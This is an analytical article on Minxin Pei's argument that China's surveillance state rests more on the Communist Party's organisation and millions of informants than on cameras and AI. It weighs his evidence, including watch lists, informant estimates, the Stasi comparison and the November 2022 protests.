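# Minxin Pei on Technology and Surveillance in China

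## Who Minxin Pei is and what question he answers

Minxin Pei is a Chinese-American political scientist who studies how the Chinese Communist Party governs and why it has stayed in power. He comes from Shanghai, earned his doctorate at Harvard and is a professor of government at Claremont McKenna College. He also edits *China Leadership Monitor*, a journal on Chinese politics, and for many years wrote a column for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers. He argues that the party watches its opponents mainly through its own organisation and millions of informants. In his view, cameras, phone tracking and artificial intelligence (AI) greatly help this work but are not its foundation.

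China Books Review's *Minxin Pei* lists five books, beginning with *From Reform to Revolution* in 1994. In the later ones, Pei keeps returning to the problem that China grew rich without the political opening that many observers expected. *China's Trapped Transition* (2006) is about reform that stalled halfway. Pei told Barboza (2022), in *Minxin Pei on the Biggest Misperception about China's Surveillance State*, that it stalled because the half-reformed economy served officials well by the 2000s, and further reform would have meant more competition for state firms and less control for officials. *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016) covers the corruption that spread in the same years, and *The Sentinel State* (2024) is about surveillance.

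*The Broken China Dream*, published in December 2025, gives the longer history. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025), Pei traces Xi Jinping's one-man rule back to choices that Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader after Mao, made in the 1980s. Deng let private business grow but kept the state's hold on key industries, and he opposed any reform that might threaten the party's power. Liberal leaders had a narrow chance to change course in that decade, but lost it when the party purged them after the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Deng's safeguards against another Mao were vague, and nobody had the means to enforce them. Fast growth without political checks then corrupted so many senior officials that Xi was later able to use investigations to destroy his rivals. Pei calls Xi's rise "an accident waiting to happen", and he had sketched the same argument in a Journal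 of Democracy essay, *China: From Tiananmen to Neo-Stalinism* (2020). Digital technology plays no part in this explanation. The publisher's description of *The Broken China Dream* (2025) treats mass surveillance as one of the results of China's path, alongside hard authoritarianism and one-man rule.

Pei considers whether digital technology explains why the party has kept power, and answers no for two separate reasons. Speaking to his own journal, China Leadership Monitor, in February 2024, he gave surveillance of every kind only "partial credit" for the party's success since 1989, because a booming economy had kept most people satisfied and potential enemies few. Within surveillance, he credited labour and organisation more than machines. His *Foreign Affairs* essay that month makes a bolder claim, that the work of informers and spies is critical to the regime's survival. Both claims can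 be true, because surveillance may be necessary without being sufficient. The more cautious one fits his evidence better, however, because counts of informants and watch lists can show how the party watches people, but not what would have happened to the party without this surveillance.

### Where he has made the argument

Pei's columns are the wrong place to look for his work on technology and surveillance. Project Syndicate's author page, *Minxin Pei*, listed 99 commentaries since 2006 when it was last archived in September 2025. The latest, from 24 January 2023, is about economic growth. The Mail & Guardian, a South African paper that reprints some of the columns, had nothing newer on its own *Minxin Pei* page in November 2026, where the last piece listed was about the zero-Covid protests. According to the Wikipedia article *Minxin Pei*, he wrote for Bloomberg Opinion in 2023 and 2024.

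In an earlier column, *The Coronavirus is a Disease of Chinese Autocracy*, Pei (2020) blamed the slow response to the outbreak in Wuhan on secrecy and censorship. In the text that The Strategist reprinted, he mentions technology only in passing, noting that China could monitor disease far better than during the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 and that tighter control of the internet and the media had made the censors' job easier. It was Xiao Qiang (2020), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attacked Xi's "high-tech despotism" in a Project Syndicate column a few weeks later.

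Pei made the argument to Barboza in February 2022, while he was still working on *The Sentinel State*. He said the biggest misperception about Chinese surveillance is that it is high tech, when it is "incredibly low tech", and that the low-tech part scared him more. The book, which Harvard University Press published in February 2024, is his fullest treatment of the argument. He spent six years collecting data for it, largely from the yearbooks in which local governments and police forces report their own accomplishments.

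Pei then gave a series of interviews, beginning with the podcast Democracy Paradox (2024) on 13 February, the day of publication. He spoke to Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, in March. Project Syndicate, where he already had readers, published *Minxin Pei Says More* on the subject on 16 April. He talked to Kuo (2024), in *'The Sentinel State'*, for The Diplomat in May, and to the American public radio station WBUR, in *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), in June. That October he told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, that people often focus too much on technology itself. Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* (2025), which summarises a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, suggests that he held the same position a year later. In 2026 he has been speaking about *The Broken China Dream*, for instance to Anushree (2026), in *Anticipating Autocracies*.

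### The view he disputes

Pei calls it "the prevailing view" that facial recognition, big data and similar technologies are the pillars of the Chinese surveillance state. A surveillance state here means one whose institutions systematically watch people it regards as political threats, as well as ordinary suspects.

An influential version came from Xiao (2019), whose *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* appeared a year before his column. It described video cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies speakers on phone calls, and a sweeping programme of DNA collection. It also covered the social credit system, a set of government programmes to record and reward or punish conduct, which officials then hoped would assess every citizen. Xiao's central claim was that with enough data, officials can anticipate protests and surges of online opinion, and so act before opposition forms. In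 his account, police visits and arrests supplement digital monitoring.

The best-known book on this view is *Surveillance State* (2022), by the Wall Street Journal reporters Josh Chin and Liza Lin. Dobson (2022) reviewed it for the Journal of Democracy in *The Mandarin in the Machine*, and took from it that mass data collection that feeds AI has replaced workplace informants and spying neighbours, and that the party uses the data to pick out likely troublemakers before they act. Chin and Lin report that the system serves a police state in Xinjiang, the north-western home of the Uyghurs. In rich cities such as Hangzhou, it clears traffic and speeds up ambulances, and the party hopes that this convenience will keep the middle class content.

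Dobson's summary also shows that Chin and Lin were less sweeping than the story of replacement suggests. They report that government data are scattered among thousands of agencies that communicate poorly, and that local officials have reasons to sabotage a system that might expose their own failings. They also suggest that the party may be exaggerating its powers, since people who believe they are being watched behave accordingly. Similar doubts were already in print when the headlines were at their most alarming. Human Rights Watch's *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018) listed frightening plans, from talking cars to predictive policing, and argued that the government would not achieve its aims so easily. So Pei is arguing more against a common impression than against everything its best-known writers said. He told Democracy Paradox that Chin and Lin had described the high-tech system very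 well, but objected that this system is very recent and the organisation beneath it is much older.

His second complaint, which he made to China Leadership Monitor, is that nearly all coverage of the technology relies on government procurement records. These show what hardware an agency bought, but seldom how the equipment works in use or how police combine it with the work of informants and local officials. Researchers still depend heavily on such records. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a new report by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, on digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Mishel Kondi, who wrote the report, used more than 300,000 government and company procurement records.

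Pei's warning also casts doubt on his own thesis. If outsiders do not know how well the technical system performs, they cannot be sure that it comes second. He partly conceded this when Democracy Paradox asked whether the technology had lived up to its reputation inside China, and he answered that nobody outside the country knows.

Some scholars go further than Xiao or Chin and Lin and speak of "digital dictatorship". *How Authoritarianism Transforms* offers a framework for studying it and concludes that digital tools together significantly alter the nature of a dictatorship that adopts them. Pei instead uses the terms "surveillance state" and "preventive repression", and his argument relies mostly on the second.

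### Preventive repression and the lesson of 1989

Pei uses the term "preventive repression" for watching, warning and deterring opponents before they act, rather than cracking down on them afterward. The state works out who might cause trouble, tracks what they are doing, and steps in while the threat is still small. He told Democracy Paradox that this soft method spares a regime the expense and loss of investors that come with killing and jailing people.

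Pei describes two ways that surveillance works, and he does not always separate them. He told Democracy Paradox that the state deters its targets by making them aware that it is watching. He told Cheung that much surveillance is so subtle that the targets never notice, in which case it can inform the police but can hardly frighten the target. In Xinjiang the government gave up on subtlety, and Pei thinks that repression there defeated the purpose of surveillance, which is to make brutality unnecessary.

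Many kinds of people count as possible opponents. Pei gives the example of students in Beijing who formed a club to read Marx. They planned to go to southern China to fight sweatshops, and the authorities arrested them. A homeowner can also come to count as an opponent. If a local government bulldozes a house without paying for it and the owner takes the complaint to a higher level, the owner becomes a petitioner, and petitioners feature prominently on one of the official watch lists.

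Pei dates the party's modern commitment to prevention to June 1989, when the army retook Tiananmen Square in Beijing from protesters. The government says roughly 200 people died, but international sources believe the toll was much higher. Pei told WBUR that the crackdown also badly damaged the government's reputation and split the party. The leaders had won, but they never wanted to go through that again.

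The party had already built a framework for preventive surveillance in the 1950s, and under Mao, Pei told Barboza, it designated more than 20 million people as targets. That programme ended in the early 1980s, and money was so short that decade, he says, that local police had no cameras to photograph crime scenes. In Pei's reading, party leaders concluded that they had needed the army in 1989 largely because their preventive repression had failed, so they set out to repair it. The police grew from fewer than 800,000 officers to more than 2 million over the next twenty years. The party recruited informants, watched universities closely and expanded its own security bureaucracy. Advanced technology came later, with the first large digital projects starting in the late 1990s.

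Pei told WBUR in 2024 that China had no technologically advanced surveillance system until about 15 years earlier. If so, the Communist Party relied mostly on manpower to stay in power for the first two decades after Tiananmen, and facial recognition cannot explain its survival in those years. Pei does not make this argument formally, and technology may have become more important since then.

It is harder to say how much 1989 itself drove the build-up. In these interviews, Pei infers the lesson from what the party later built and cites no document in which the leaders state it. He also told Barboza that he thinks the tightening of the 2000s was mostly a response to social unrest, which began to rise in the late 1990s.

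### The Leninist party-state

Preventing protest takes constant work by a great many people, and Pei thinks few dictatorships could organise it. He argues that China can because it is a Leninist party-state, in which one disciplined, hierarchical party runs the state and has branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. "Leninist" here describes how power is organised, so a country can have such a party and a largely capitalist economy.

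Pei gives several reasons why this form suits surveillance. When the top leadership issues a priority order, it can count on the lower levels to carry it out, which he would not say with confidence of a military regime or a personal dictatorship. The party has almost 100 million members, so it has people nearly everywhere it wants to look. It also controls much of the economy. Pei told Democracy Paradox that in a state company with 10,000 employees, the party can direct the managers and party secretaries to set up a spying network, which is far harder to do in a private firm. And because the party has a say over jobs, business permits and places in graduate school, it can recruit helpers cheaply. Pei told Cheung that a huge number of people do security work, but few of them are on the payroll.

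This is also why he doubts that China can export its system. Another government can buy the cameras, but it cannot buy the party.

East Germany complicates this part of the argument. It too had a Leninist party, and by Pei's own figures its secret police, the Stasi, had about 190,000 informants at the end, a little over 1 per cent of the population and close to the share he estimates for China. The regime fell anyway, so a Leninist party and a dense network of informers cannot be enough to keep a government in power. Pei's account allows for this, because he also credits China's economic record with much of the Chinese party's success and thinks the party has organised its security work better than the Soviet bloc did. His main example is the political-legal committee, which he says no Soviet-bloc regime had. This party body oversees the police and domestic security at each level of government.

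## The party organisation and informants behind surveillance

Around the turn of each year, China's central political-legal committee calls in the country's security chiefs for two days and sets the priorities for domestic security work. The provinces hold their own conferences within about a month, then the cities, then the counties, and by the end of February county officials everywhere have their instructions. Pei described this schedule in *The CCP’s Domestic Security Taskmaster*, published in China Leadership Monitor in 2021.

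The committees that pass the orders down are small. Most county committees had about twenty posts in the late 2010s, and one in a district of 140,000 people had a staff of six. They don't have enough staff to follow people themselves, so they coordinate those who do. Other officials listen to them because they screen appointments and promotions in the police and courts, and because their heads belong to the local party leadership. In late December 2015, according to its log, the committee in Shenzhen's Futian district was monitoring food vendors who had lost money at a festival, petitioners defrauded by an online fundraising platform, and army veterans who wanted to take aid to landslide victims. Pei sees insecurity in this, "if not paranoia". Much of it is also routine work to settle local disputes, which is hard to separate from political surveillance in these records.

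Pei worked out how the system operates from fragments of this kind. His main source was the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish, and he told China Leadership Monitor that some sensitive information is bound to leak into them. He also used policing textbooks and police gazettes, which are the official histories of local forces. In *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”* (Behuniak, 2024), he said that he found many of the yearbooks and gazettes in a Hong Kong library, and that the government released far more in the 1990s and early 2000s than it does today. He also interviewed exiled dissidents, and *Pei’s Sentinel State* (Alrawi, 2024) notes that the book includes excerpts from leaked official documents. Pei had not been back to China for about nine years when the book came out.

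### Dividing the work

Pei uses the term "distributed surveillance" for the way the party divides surveillance among police, other agencies, employers, universities and neighbourhood bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police, has a political branch that investigates dissidents, unregistered churches and protest organisers. The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, watches people with foreign connections and seems to do much of the spying on ethnic minorities. Officers at neighbourhood police stations carry out routine checks. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei (2024) describes an activist whom the political police watched until she travelled to Taiwan in 2011. When she came back, the provincial state security bureau took over her case and assigned an agent to her.

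Outside the police, the party can call on almost any organisation it controls. By 1997 Wuhan had 370 "national security small groups" inside government agencies, firms and other institutions. Pei told Kuo that universities and companies pay their own security staff and cover the cost of gathering information, so the police don't have to pay for a good part of the work.

The arrangement saves money and protects the party from its own police. Pei told WBUR that colleagues overthrow dictators more often than crowds do, and that an agency with all the agents and all the information could turn on the party, but no agency in China has both. He told Democracy Paradox that the party also limits its security chiefs to one term, and that Xi kept the head of the central political-legal committee off the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body.

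### The two watch lists

The police keep the Key Populations list under written rules from their ministry. It consists mostly of former prisoners, who stay on it for five years after release, along with criminal suspects and drug users. Pei told Behuniak that only about 3 per cent of the people on the list count as political threats. Officers have to check on each person and fill in forms, and some of Pei's sources say the officers dislike the programme. It relies on household registration, which ties people to a home address, so it works badly when they move around.

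Local authorities keep the Key Individuals list, and Pei has never seen a government document that explains how it works. He infers that officials who know a person decide whether to list them, and that the political-legal committee then sends the details to a national database that police anywhere can consult. The list typically includes frequent petitioners, protesters, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. *China’s Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets* describes commercial software for managing such lists, which has fields for bank and social media accounts, psychological evaluations, drug users' urine tests and the content of petitioners' complaints.

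Pei has given different figures for the combined size of the two lists. He gave China Leadership Monitor a range of 7.3 to 12.7 million people. He told Cheung in an interview that the lists cover 0.76 to 0.91 per cent of the population, or 10.6 to 12.7 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. The upper ends of the two ranges match, but the lower ends differ by more than 3 million.

Pei's interview with Behuniak suggests where the percentages come from. He put Key Populations at 35 people in every 10,000, or about 5 million, and said that Key Individuals is 15 to 50 per cent larger. Together they make up 0.75 to 0.88 per cent of the population, or 10.5 to 12.3 million people, close to the range he gave Cheung. Pei does not explain the lower bound of 7.3 million in any of these interviews. It might allow for people who are on both lists, since he names members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual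 movement, as targets of each. His local rates support a range of 10 to 13 million instead. He has also given estimates of 8 to 12 million and, on WBUR, about 15 million.

All these figures are well below the "tens of millions" in the title of the piece on software. Some of the products it describes also cover internal migrants and clergy from state-approved religious groups, so a broader definition of a target may partly explain the gap.

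### What informants do

Pei estimates that 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are *xinxiyuan*, the most numerous category of informants. Local party organisations seem to recruit them. The police separately run *teqing*, special intelligence agents with secret files, and *ermu*, the "eyes and ears" of officers on the beat. According to a rare account in a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10 per cent of police informants infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watch places such as stations and shopping malls, and the rest pass on whatever they hear.

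Some people volunteer as informants for the rewards, which for a student may include party membership. Others find it hard to refuse. Pei gave WBUR the example of a taxi driver who needs the authorities to renew his licence every year. Such a driver will probably sign up and then do as little as possible.

Local reports show an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, from which Pei concludes that about 60 per cent of informants contribute nothing. That is a minimum, because the share is higher if some informants file more than one report. Pei told Behuniak that only about a quarter of the information goes any further. Officials class about 3 per cent of all the information as "enemy intelligence", which covers dissidents, banned religious groups and suspected terrorists. Another 20 to 30 per cent is about how people react to government policy and political events, and some 70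 per cent is about social conditions such as unemployment and house prices. At these rates, a hundred informants (xinxiyuan) would produce forty reports, of which ten would go further and about one would be classed as enemy intelligence.

This is little output from what Pei presents as a core part of the system. He gives two reasons why informants are still useful. The party wants to know about discontent before it turns into protest, so a report about lay-offs may be more useful than one about a known dissident. He also thinks that informants deter people even when they report nothing, because people who suspect a colleague or neighbour of informing are reluctant to organise anything. The breakdown of reports supports the first reason quite well. The second is plausible, but Pei does not measure how much distrust informants create or how many protests that distrust has prevented.

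Police-run informants sometimes produce the kind of intelligence the party wants. In 2008 the political police in Miyi county, Sichuan, said their informants had warned them early that teachers at a middle school were using the internet to organise a strike. However, the claim comes from the county's own yearbook, a type of publication that exists to record successes.

### Sensitive dates and the limit on numbers

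Surveillance is most intense around what officials call sensitive dates, such as the national legislature's March session or the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown. Before the March session, police and local officials visit people on the lists to check that they are at home and tell them to stay there. "You cannot send a robot to do the job," Pei told Democracy Paradox. Local authorities assign a team of five people to watch each of some targets.

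The political police are too few to carry out surveillance alone. Pei told Barboza in 2022 that a county bureau has perhaps 10 to 15 such officers, and guessed that there are about 100,000 nationwide. With nearly 3,000 counties, that would mean fewer than 45,000 officers at county level, so most of the 100,000 would have to work at higher levels. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei estimated that there are 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. He assumed that the political branch makes up 3 to 5 per cent of police nationwide. Its share was 2.4 per cent in the city of Puyang in 1993 and 5.7 per cent in a district of Urumqi in 2012.

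The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people in 1989. At that ratio, China would need about 8.4 million secret police, four times its uniformed force. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Stasi combined work that China splits between two ministries, and because Chinese neighbourhood police do much of the routine watching. Pei allows for some of this by supposing that only half the Stasi spied on East Germans for political reasons. Even on that assumption, East Germany had at least forty times as many political police per person as China does by his figures.

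Informants made up about the same share of the population in East Germany as in China, but East Germany had only about two for each Stasi officer. China has around a hundred or more informants, called *xinxiyuan*, for every political police officer, and it can manage so many only because party cells run them. Most *xinxiyuan* differ from Stasi informants because they report mainly on social conditions. The police's *teqing* are probably a closer equivalent, and Pei estimates that they make up only about 0.04 per cent of the population.

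Pei thinks the system needs all these helpers because there are too few police to watch everyone on the lists. If 100,000 political police divided the 7.3 to 12.7 million listed people among themselves, each officer would have 73 to 127 people to watch. In teams of five, the same officers could watch only 20,000 people at once, even if none of them ever went off duty. All 2 million uniformed police could cover 400,000, at most about one in eighteen of those listed. In practice, neighbourhood police deal with most of the former offenders, and few targets ever get a team of five. But whoever watches the rest has to cost little and already be nearby, like a neighbour or the gate attendant at a housing compound.

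Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest or other anti-government activity. That would add 14 million people to monitor, or as many as 267 in total per political police officer. Informants might also become harder to recruit, since unhappy people may not want to spy for the government and those who do may expect more in return. Local governments would struggle to pay more, because they already cover about 85 per cent of domestic security spending and many are short of cash.

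The 2 per cent figure illustrates the problem, but Pei has not shown that the system would break down at that point, and officials could concentrate on the most dangerous people and neglect the others. China's own history also suggests there is no fixed limit. The Maoist state had about 20 million targets, more than 2 per cent of a population below a billion if all were on the books at once, and only about 400,000 police. But Mao's police controlled these people crudely, by taking away their freedom to move. Discontent might overwhelm the quieter system that came after 1989, and Pei expects the party to fall back on harsher methods if that system fails.

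Another weakness of the lists, which extra staff would not fix, is that they contain only people the state already suspects. Pei told WBUR that those who protested against the Covid lockdowns in November 2022 were not on them. Olivia Cheung of King's College London, who reviewed the book for *Pacific Affairs*, highlights his suggestion that the system's effectiveness may lead the party to neglect greater threats. She writes that the threat in 2022 was widespread anger at the lockdowns.

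### How far the evidence reaches

Reviewers have mostly admired Pei's use of sources. Olivia Cheung says he successfully combines diverse official records on a subject that is very hard to research, and she finds the importance of the party's Leninist structure "well-proven". Alrawi considers the argument robust but would have liked more theory, for instance on how surveillance discourages people from speaking. Song Yongyi, a retired professor at California State University, Los Angeles, gives the fullest account of the numbers in his Chinese-language review, *裴敏欣《哨兵国家》* (2024), and welcomes them as a corrective to online rumour. None of the three reviewers tests the national totals against independent evidence.

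Song reproduces the only long series that Pei found, which gives the number of *teqing* the Shaanxi police used in selected years from 1957 to 2003. In 2003 there were 14,004, about 4 for every 10,000 people in the province. Pei applies that rate to China's 2020 population and gets 560,000. For the *ermu*, he starts from at least 556,000 officers in police stations, each of whom is supposed to recruit two a year. He assumes that three-quarters of them do, which gives 834,000 recruits. Both estimates could be far off, because the first applies one province's rate to the whole country seventeen years later and the second relies on a guess about how many officers meet an official target.

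The Shaanxi figures also do not fit well with Pei's account of a build-up after the Tiananmen crackdown. The number of *teqing* there rose from 538 in 1980 to 6,691 in 1988, the year before the crackdown. It jumped to 9,975 in 1989 and then grew by only 40 per cent over the next fourteen years. Figures from one province are not conclusive, and the police may have been rebuilding a network that the Cultural Revolution had destroyed. Still, if Shaanxi was typical, the recruitment of police informants was well under way in the 1980s, which Pei describes as poor and comparatively relaxed.

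The series stops in 2003, just before China began to build its national camera network, so it cannot show whether the police needed fewer informants once they had cameras and phone tracking, or recruited more. Pei acknowledges that he cannot read a trend from it and guesses that numbers have been stable, because it is hard to get people to spy on one another. His estimate of the number of xinxiyuan is more useful here. Chinascope, which gives a slightly higher range of 10.2 to 15.8 million, says the estimate refers to the 2010s, when the cameras were already in place, so the party was evidently still recruiting informants on a large scale then.

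Local records are much better evidence of how the system works than of how big it is. When yearbooks from many provinces mention the same lists, categories of intelligence and operations on sensitive dates, it is reasonable to conclude that these practices are national. But a national total is reliable only if the places that disclosed figures are typical of those that did not, and nobody outside the Chinese government can check that. Pei calls his estimate of the xinxiyuan rough, and the other totals should be treated with the same caution.

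### What China can export

In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Why China Can't Export Its Model of Surveillance*, Pei calls the Chinese security apparatus "impossible to export" because it cannot function without millions of informers, many of them unpaid. A foreign government without the Chinese party's hold over people's lives would struggle to recruit or keep that many informants. China has a similar problem when it tries to watch its own citizens abroad, where, as Pei told Cheung, it lacks the organisation and leverage it has at home.

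The title overstates the claim Pei defends. He told Kuo that authoritarian governments that import Chinese equipment will see "a real and substantial improvement" in their surveillance. The equipment is fairly cheap, China has tested it in use, and Chinese companies can service it cheaply. But the buyers will not get China's level of control.

For people living under such a government, the improvement may matter more than the shortfall. A ruler who wants to track a few hundred opposition figures in the capital does not need informants in every village. Pei's argument is also weaker for other Leninist party-states, such as Vietnam, which might combine their own party networks with Chinese equipment much as China does. Pei takes the exports seriously in his advice to Western governments. He told Kuo that sanctions on Chinese manufacturers would have only a modest long-term effect, and that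 the best response is to make people in the importing countries aware of what their governments are buying.

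## What digital technology adds and where it fails

China built the technical side of its surveillance in stages, and Pei thinks the government did this intelligently. He told Democracy Paradox that the police got a computer network in the late 1990s and then put cameras in the cities. A later programme upgraded the cameras and extended them to the countryside. The current stage is an attempt to combine technology with labour.

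### From Golden Shield to grid management

The police network, the Golden Shield Project, dates from 1998. Before it, Pei says, the police lacked secure modern communications. The project gave them a closed digital network, national databases modeled on the FBI's, and the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. By the time Pei wrote *China's Social Credit System* (2020), officers could instantly call up key personal data on most Chinese adults.

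The police get much of their information without informants. Pei told Barboza that hotels send each guest's identity to the police at check-in, and that internet cafés must install a card reader that shows the police who is using which computer. The police take no action against most people, but the system alerts local officers when someone on a watch list is in their area. Pei says officers will "come and grab" anyone whose risk rating is red.

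Skynet, which began in about 2005 and took roughly a decade to complete, added cameras and sensors on city streets and highways and in shopping malls and airports. The Ministry of Public Security runs it, and only the police have access. Facial recognition was not good enough to use when Skynet began, so the early footage was presumably most useful to officers who already knew where and when to look.

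Sharp Eyes, which Pei dates to 2016, came after the technology had matured. He told Kuo that local political-legal committees are responsible for it, and that local governments, businesses and housing compounds build and pay for many of its parts. The police have full access. Some of Sharp Eyes replaces old Skynet equipment, and a large part covers the countryside. Pei suspects it is less secure and less advanced than Skynet because so many bodies build it.

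ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg's study of some 76,000 government procurement notices, describes what local officials wanted from their cameras. In 2019 Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, planned 300 facial recognition cameras for places such as grocery stores, kindergartens and a martial arts gym, on top of more than 1,100 ordinary ones. Police in Luchuan county wanted software that would compare passing faces with up to five blacklists and sound a different alarm for each. But Chongxin county, which sought nearly 400 new cameras that year, listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, and assigned three of them to the bus station and two to a temple popular with tourists.

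Grid management relies on people to collect information. Officials divide a community into units of about 1,000 people, or 200 to 300 households. An attendant patrols each unit and uses a smartphone app to report problems with traffic, sanitation, public safety or "social stability". The reports go to a larger grid of 10,000 to 30,000 people, where officials either deal with them or pass them up. Beijing tried the idea about two decades ago, and the government began to extend it nationwide about ten years later. Pei told Cheung that the system looks perfect on paper but is still a work in progress, because someone has to pay the attendants and the reports are hard to combine.

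ChinaFile quotes a former mayor of Guangzhou as saying in 2016 that an attendant with 200 families would roughly remember who lived in the grid after a month, and could count every member of every family after six months. The app makes some of this old-fashioned neighbourhood knowledge available to officials who have never met the residents.

During the pandemic the government used both phone tracking and grid attendants, who enforced the lockdowns. Alibaba and Tencent developed the health-tracking systems, which turned a person's phone code yellow after even remote contact with someone who had tested positive. Pei told Parete that facial recognition and video were not very useful because people were indoors. He also considers the pandemic a limited test, since perhaps half the population obeyed the rules out of self-interest.

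### Phones and the comparison with the Stasi

Pei told Cheung that technology makes the Chinese system more powerful and effective than the Stasi. He thinks the system tracks people well through their mobile phones, because they cannot leave home without them. If a listed person travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know as soon as the person's phone comes on. Pei also thinks facial recognition is "pretty good" at following listed people in public.

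Officials are subject to this too. Pei says ministers and members of the party's Central Committee may not turn off their phones. He tells of a deputy governor in charge of law enforcement who turned his off while he was having an affair. A riot broke out, and nobody could reach him. Investigators found out what he had been doing, and he lost his post and went to jail.

Police can also collect phone data on the street. ChinaFile found authorities in many provinces seeking to buy Wi-Fi sniffers, devices that pick up identifying information from passing phones. Some police forces can match this information with faces from nearby cameras. Officials in Fujian also hoped to obtain people's account details on WeChat and the shopping site Taobao.

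All this is hard to reconcile with Pei's remark in 2022 that Chinese surveillance is "incredibly low tech". In the same interview he said that technology had strengthened the party's control "tremendously", and the hotel and internet café reports he described are automatic. The remark makes more sense as a claim that the low-tech part of the system is the one the party needs most.

### Masks, foil and private conversations

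Pei's main technical objection is that people can defeat the equipment cheaply. He once wrapped his iPhone in aluminium foil and called it from his house phone, and it didn't ring. He says a mask, hat or hood makes it very hard for cameras to recognise a face.

The foil works, but it helps a person on a watch list less than it might seem, because police who expect to see a phone learn something when it disappears. Pei gives switched-off phones as a reason for the home visits before sensitive dates. The visits take labour, as he argues, but police can use phone data to decide which homes to visit first.

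*How Coronavirus Beat Big Brother in China* (Kovachich, 2020) reported that early in 2020 people in surgical masks could not get through the gates of their own buildings. Engineers were already working on the problem. Panasonic had software that could identify a face with up to half of it covered, provided the face was in the database, and Chinese police have very large databases of faces. Two Chinese companies said their door-entry systems could recognise people in masks, but neither gave supporting data. Police in Beijing and Shanghai had tested software that identifies people by their walk from up to 50 metres away. Police in Luchuan wanted an algorithm that could detect hats, wigs and fake moustaches.

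These companies' promises and officials' wish lists do not show how often street cameras in China fail to recognise masked faces, but they are evidence against treating masks as a permanent limit on facial recognition. Pei told Cheung in 2024 that the technology is easy to defeat because it is "rigid", but by then companies and police had been trying to make it recognise masked faces for at least four years.

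His point about private conversation is stronger. Cameras and location data show where people are and whom they meet, but not what they intend. Pei's sources often refer to suspects' mental state, and he thinks the police need informers who can get close to people and talk to them. This gap is smaller than it would have been in 1989, because so much private conversation now takes place on phones, and Pei says the police tap the phones of their most important targets.

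### The protests of November 2022

The protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 are the best test of these claims, because the authorities failed to prevent them and then identified the participants very quickly.

The watch lists did not help against people the state did not yet suspect, and Pei gives several other reasons why the protests caught it by surprise. They broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. The authorities therefore lost much of the first 24 hours, when a crackdown can still prevent imitation. Pei also told WBUR that Xi had not wanted to relax the zero-Covid policy before he secured a third term that October. Pei suspects that the people around Xi did not want to tell him how bad things were.

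The failure counts against Xiao's claim in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that big data lets officials anticipate protests. The government had tracked people's movements through their phones for much of the pandemic and was still unprepared.

It is awkward for Pei's argument as well, because informants' reports on social conditions are supposed to give the party early warning of discontent. Either the informants missed the anger over the lockdowns or their reports had no effect on the leadership. If Pei is right about Xi's advisers and about the officials waiting for orders, much of the fault lay with the top-down party organisation that Pei considers the system's great strength.

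The police response to the protests fits Pei's argument even less well. Many of the protesters were young and expected facial recognition, so they wore masks and hoodies, but they carried their phones. Pei says that the police used location data to work out who had been in the area and visited every one of them. By his account, the authorities crushed the protests within 48 hours and arrested most of the participants. He does not say in these interviews how he knows what methods the police used. But if he is right, the police used phone data to find people who were on no list, and they did not need an informant to do it. Pei opens his *Foreign Affairs* essay with this episode and then argues that informers matter more than cameras or artificial intelligence, although informers play no part in his account of the episode.

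Some of the evidence favours Pei. The police turned to phones, which suggests that the masks gave some protection, though location data may just have been quicker to use. Officers still had to go and find people. The technology also helped only after the protests had begun, so it supported the costly, reactive repression that the party had wanted to avoid since 1989. Protesters can also learn to leave their phones at home, but that would be a big sacrifice if, as Pei says, people can no longer live without them.

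### What procurement records can show

Batke and Ohlberg largely agree with Pei about the limits of procurement records. They warn that these records don't reliably show what officials install or how well they use it.

Their study still gets more out of the records than Pei's complaint would suggest. Many notices have long supplements in which officials explain whom they want to watch, and sometimes what is wrong with their existing equipment. In Shawan county, Xinjiang, a 200-page study from 2017 found that the county's 484 cameras fed into separate systems, and that shops and housing compounds had not installed enough of their own. It recommended 4,791 new cameras and a platform to give the police private footage from hotels, schools, petrol stations and other places. It recommended 70 facial recognition cameras, 50 of them in mosques.

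The records also support Pei's doubts about combining data. About 22,000 notices of awarded contracts list more than 8,500 separate state and party bodies as buyers. ChinaFile found no single database that holds all the country's surveillance data, and concluded that even a sophisticated tracking system may lose its target at a county line. In its 2015 policy on video surveillance, the government complained of inadequate planning and unstandardised networks. The build-up was therefore less methodical than Pei describes.

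It also seems to contradict his claim that police in one city know at once when a listed person arrives from another. Both could be true, because the tasks are different. A computer only has to compare an identity number with a national list to raise an alert about a hotel guest, but police who want to follow someone by camera across several counties need footage from systems that different agencies bought from different companies.

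Officials were trying to close these gaps. The number of contracts that mentioned shared video or shared platforms rose every year up to 2019, and Beijing wanted a platform for 200,000 cameras that it could expand to a million. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told ChinaFile that people who study China tend to assume such work is harder than it is. The notices stop in May 2020, so they do not show how much of this work succeeded.

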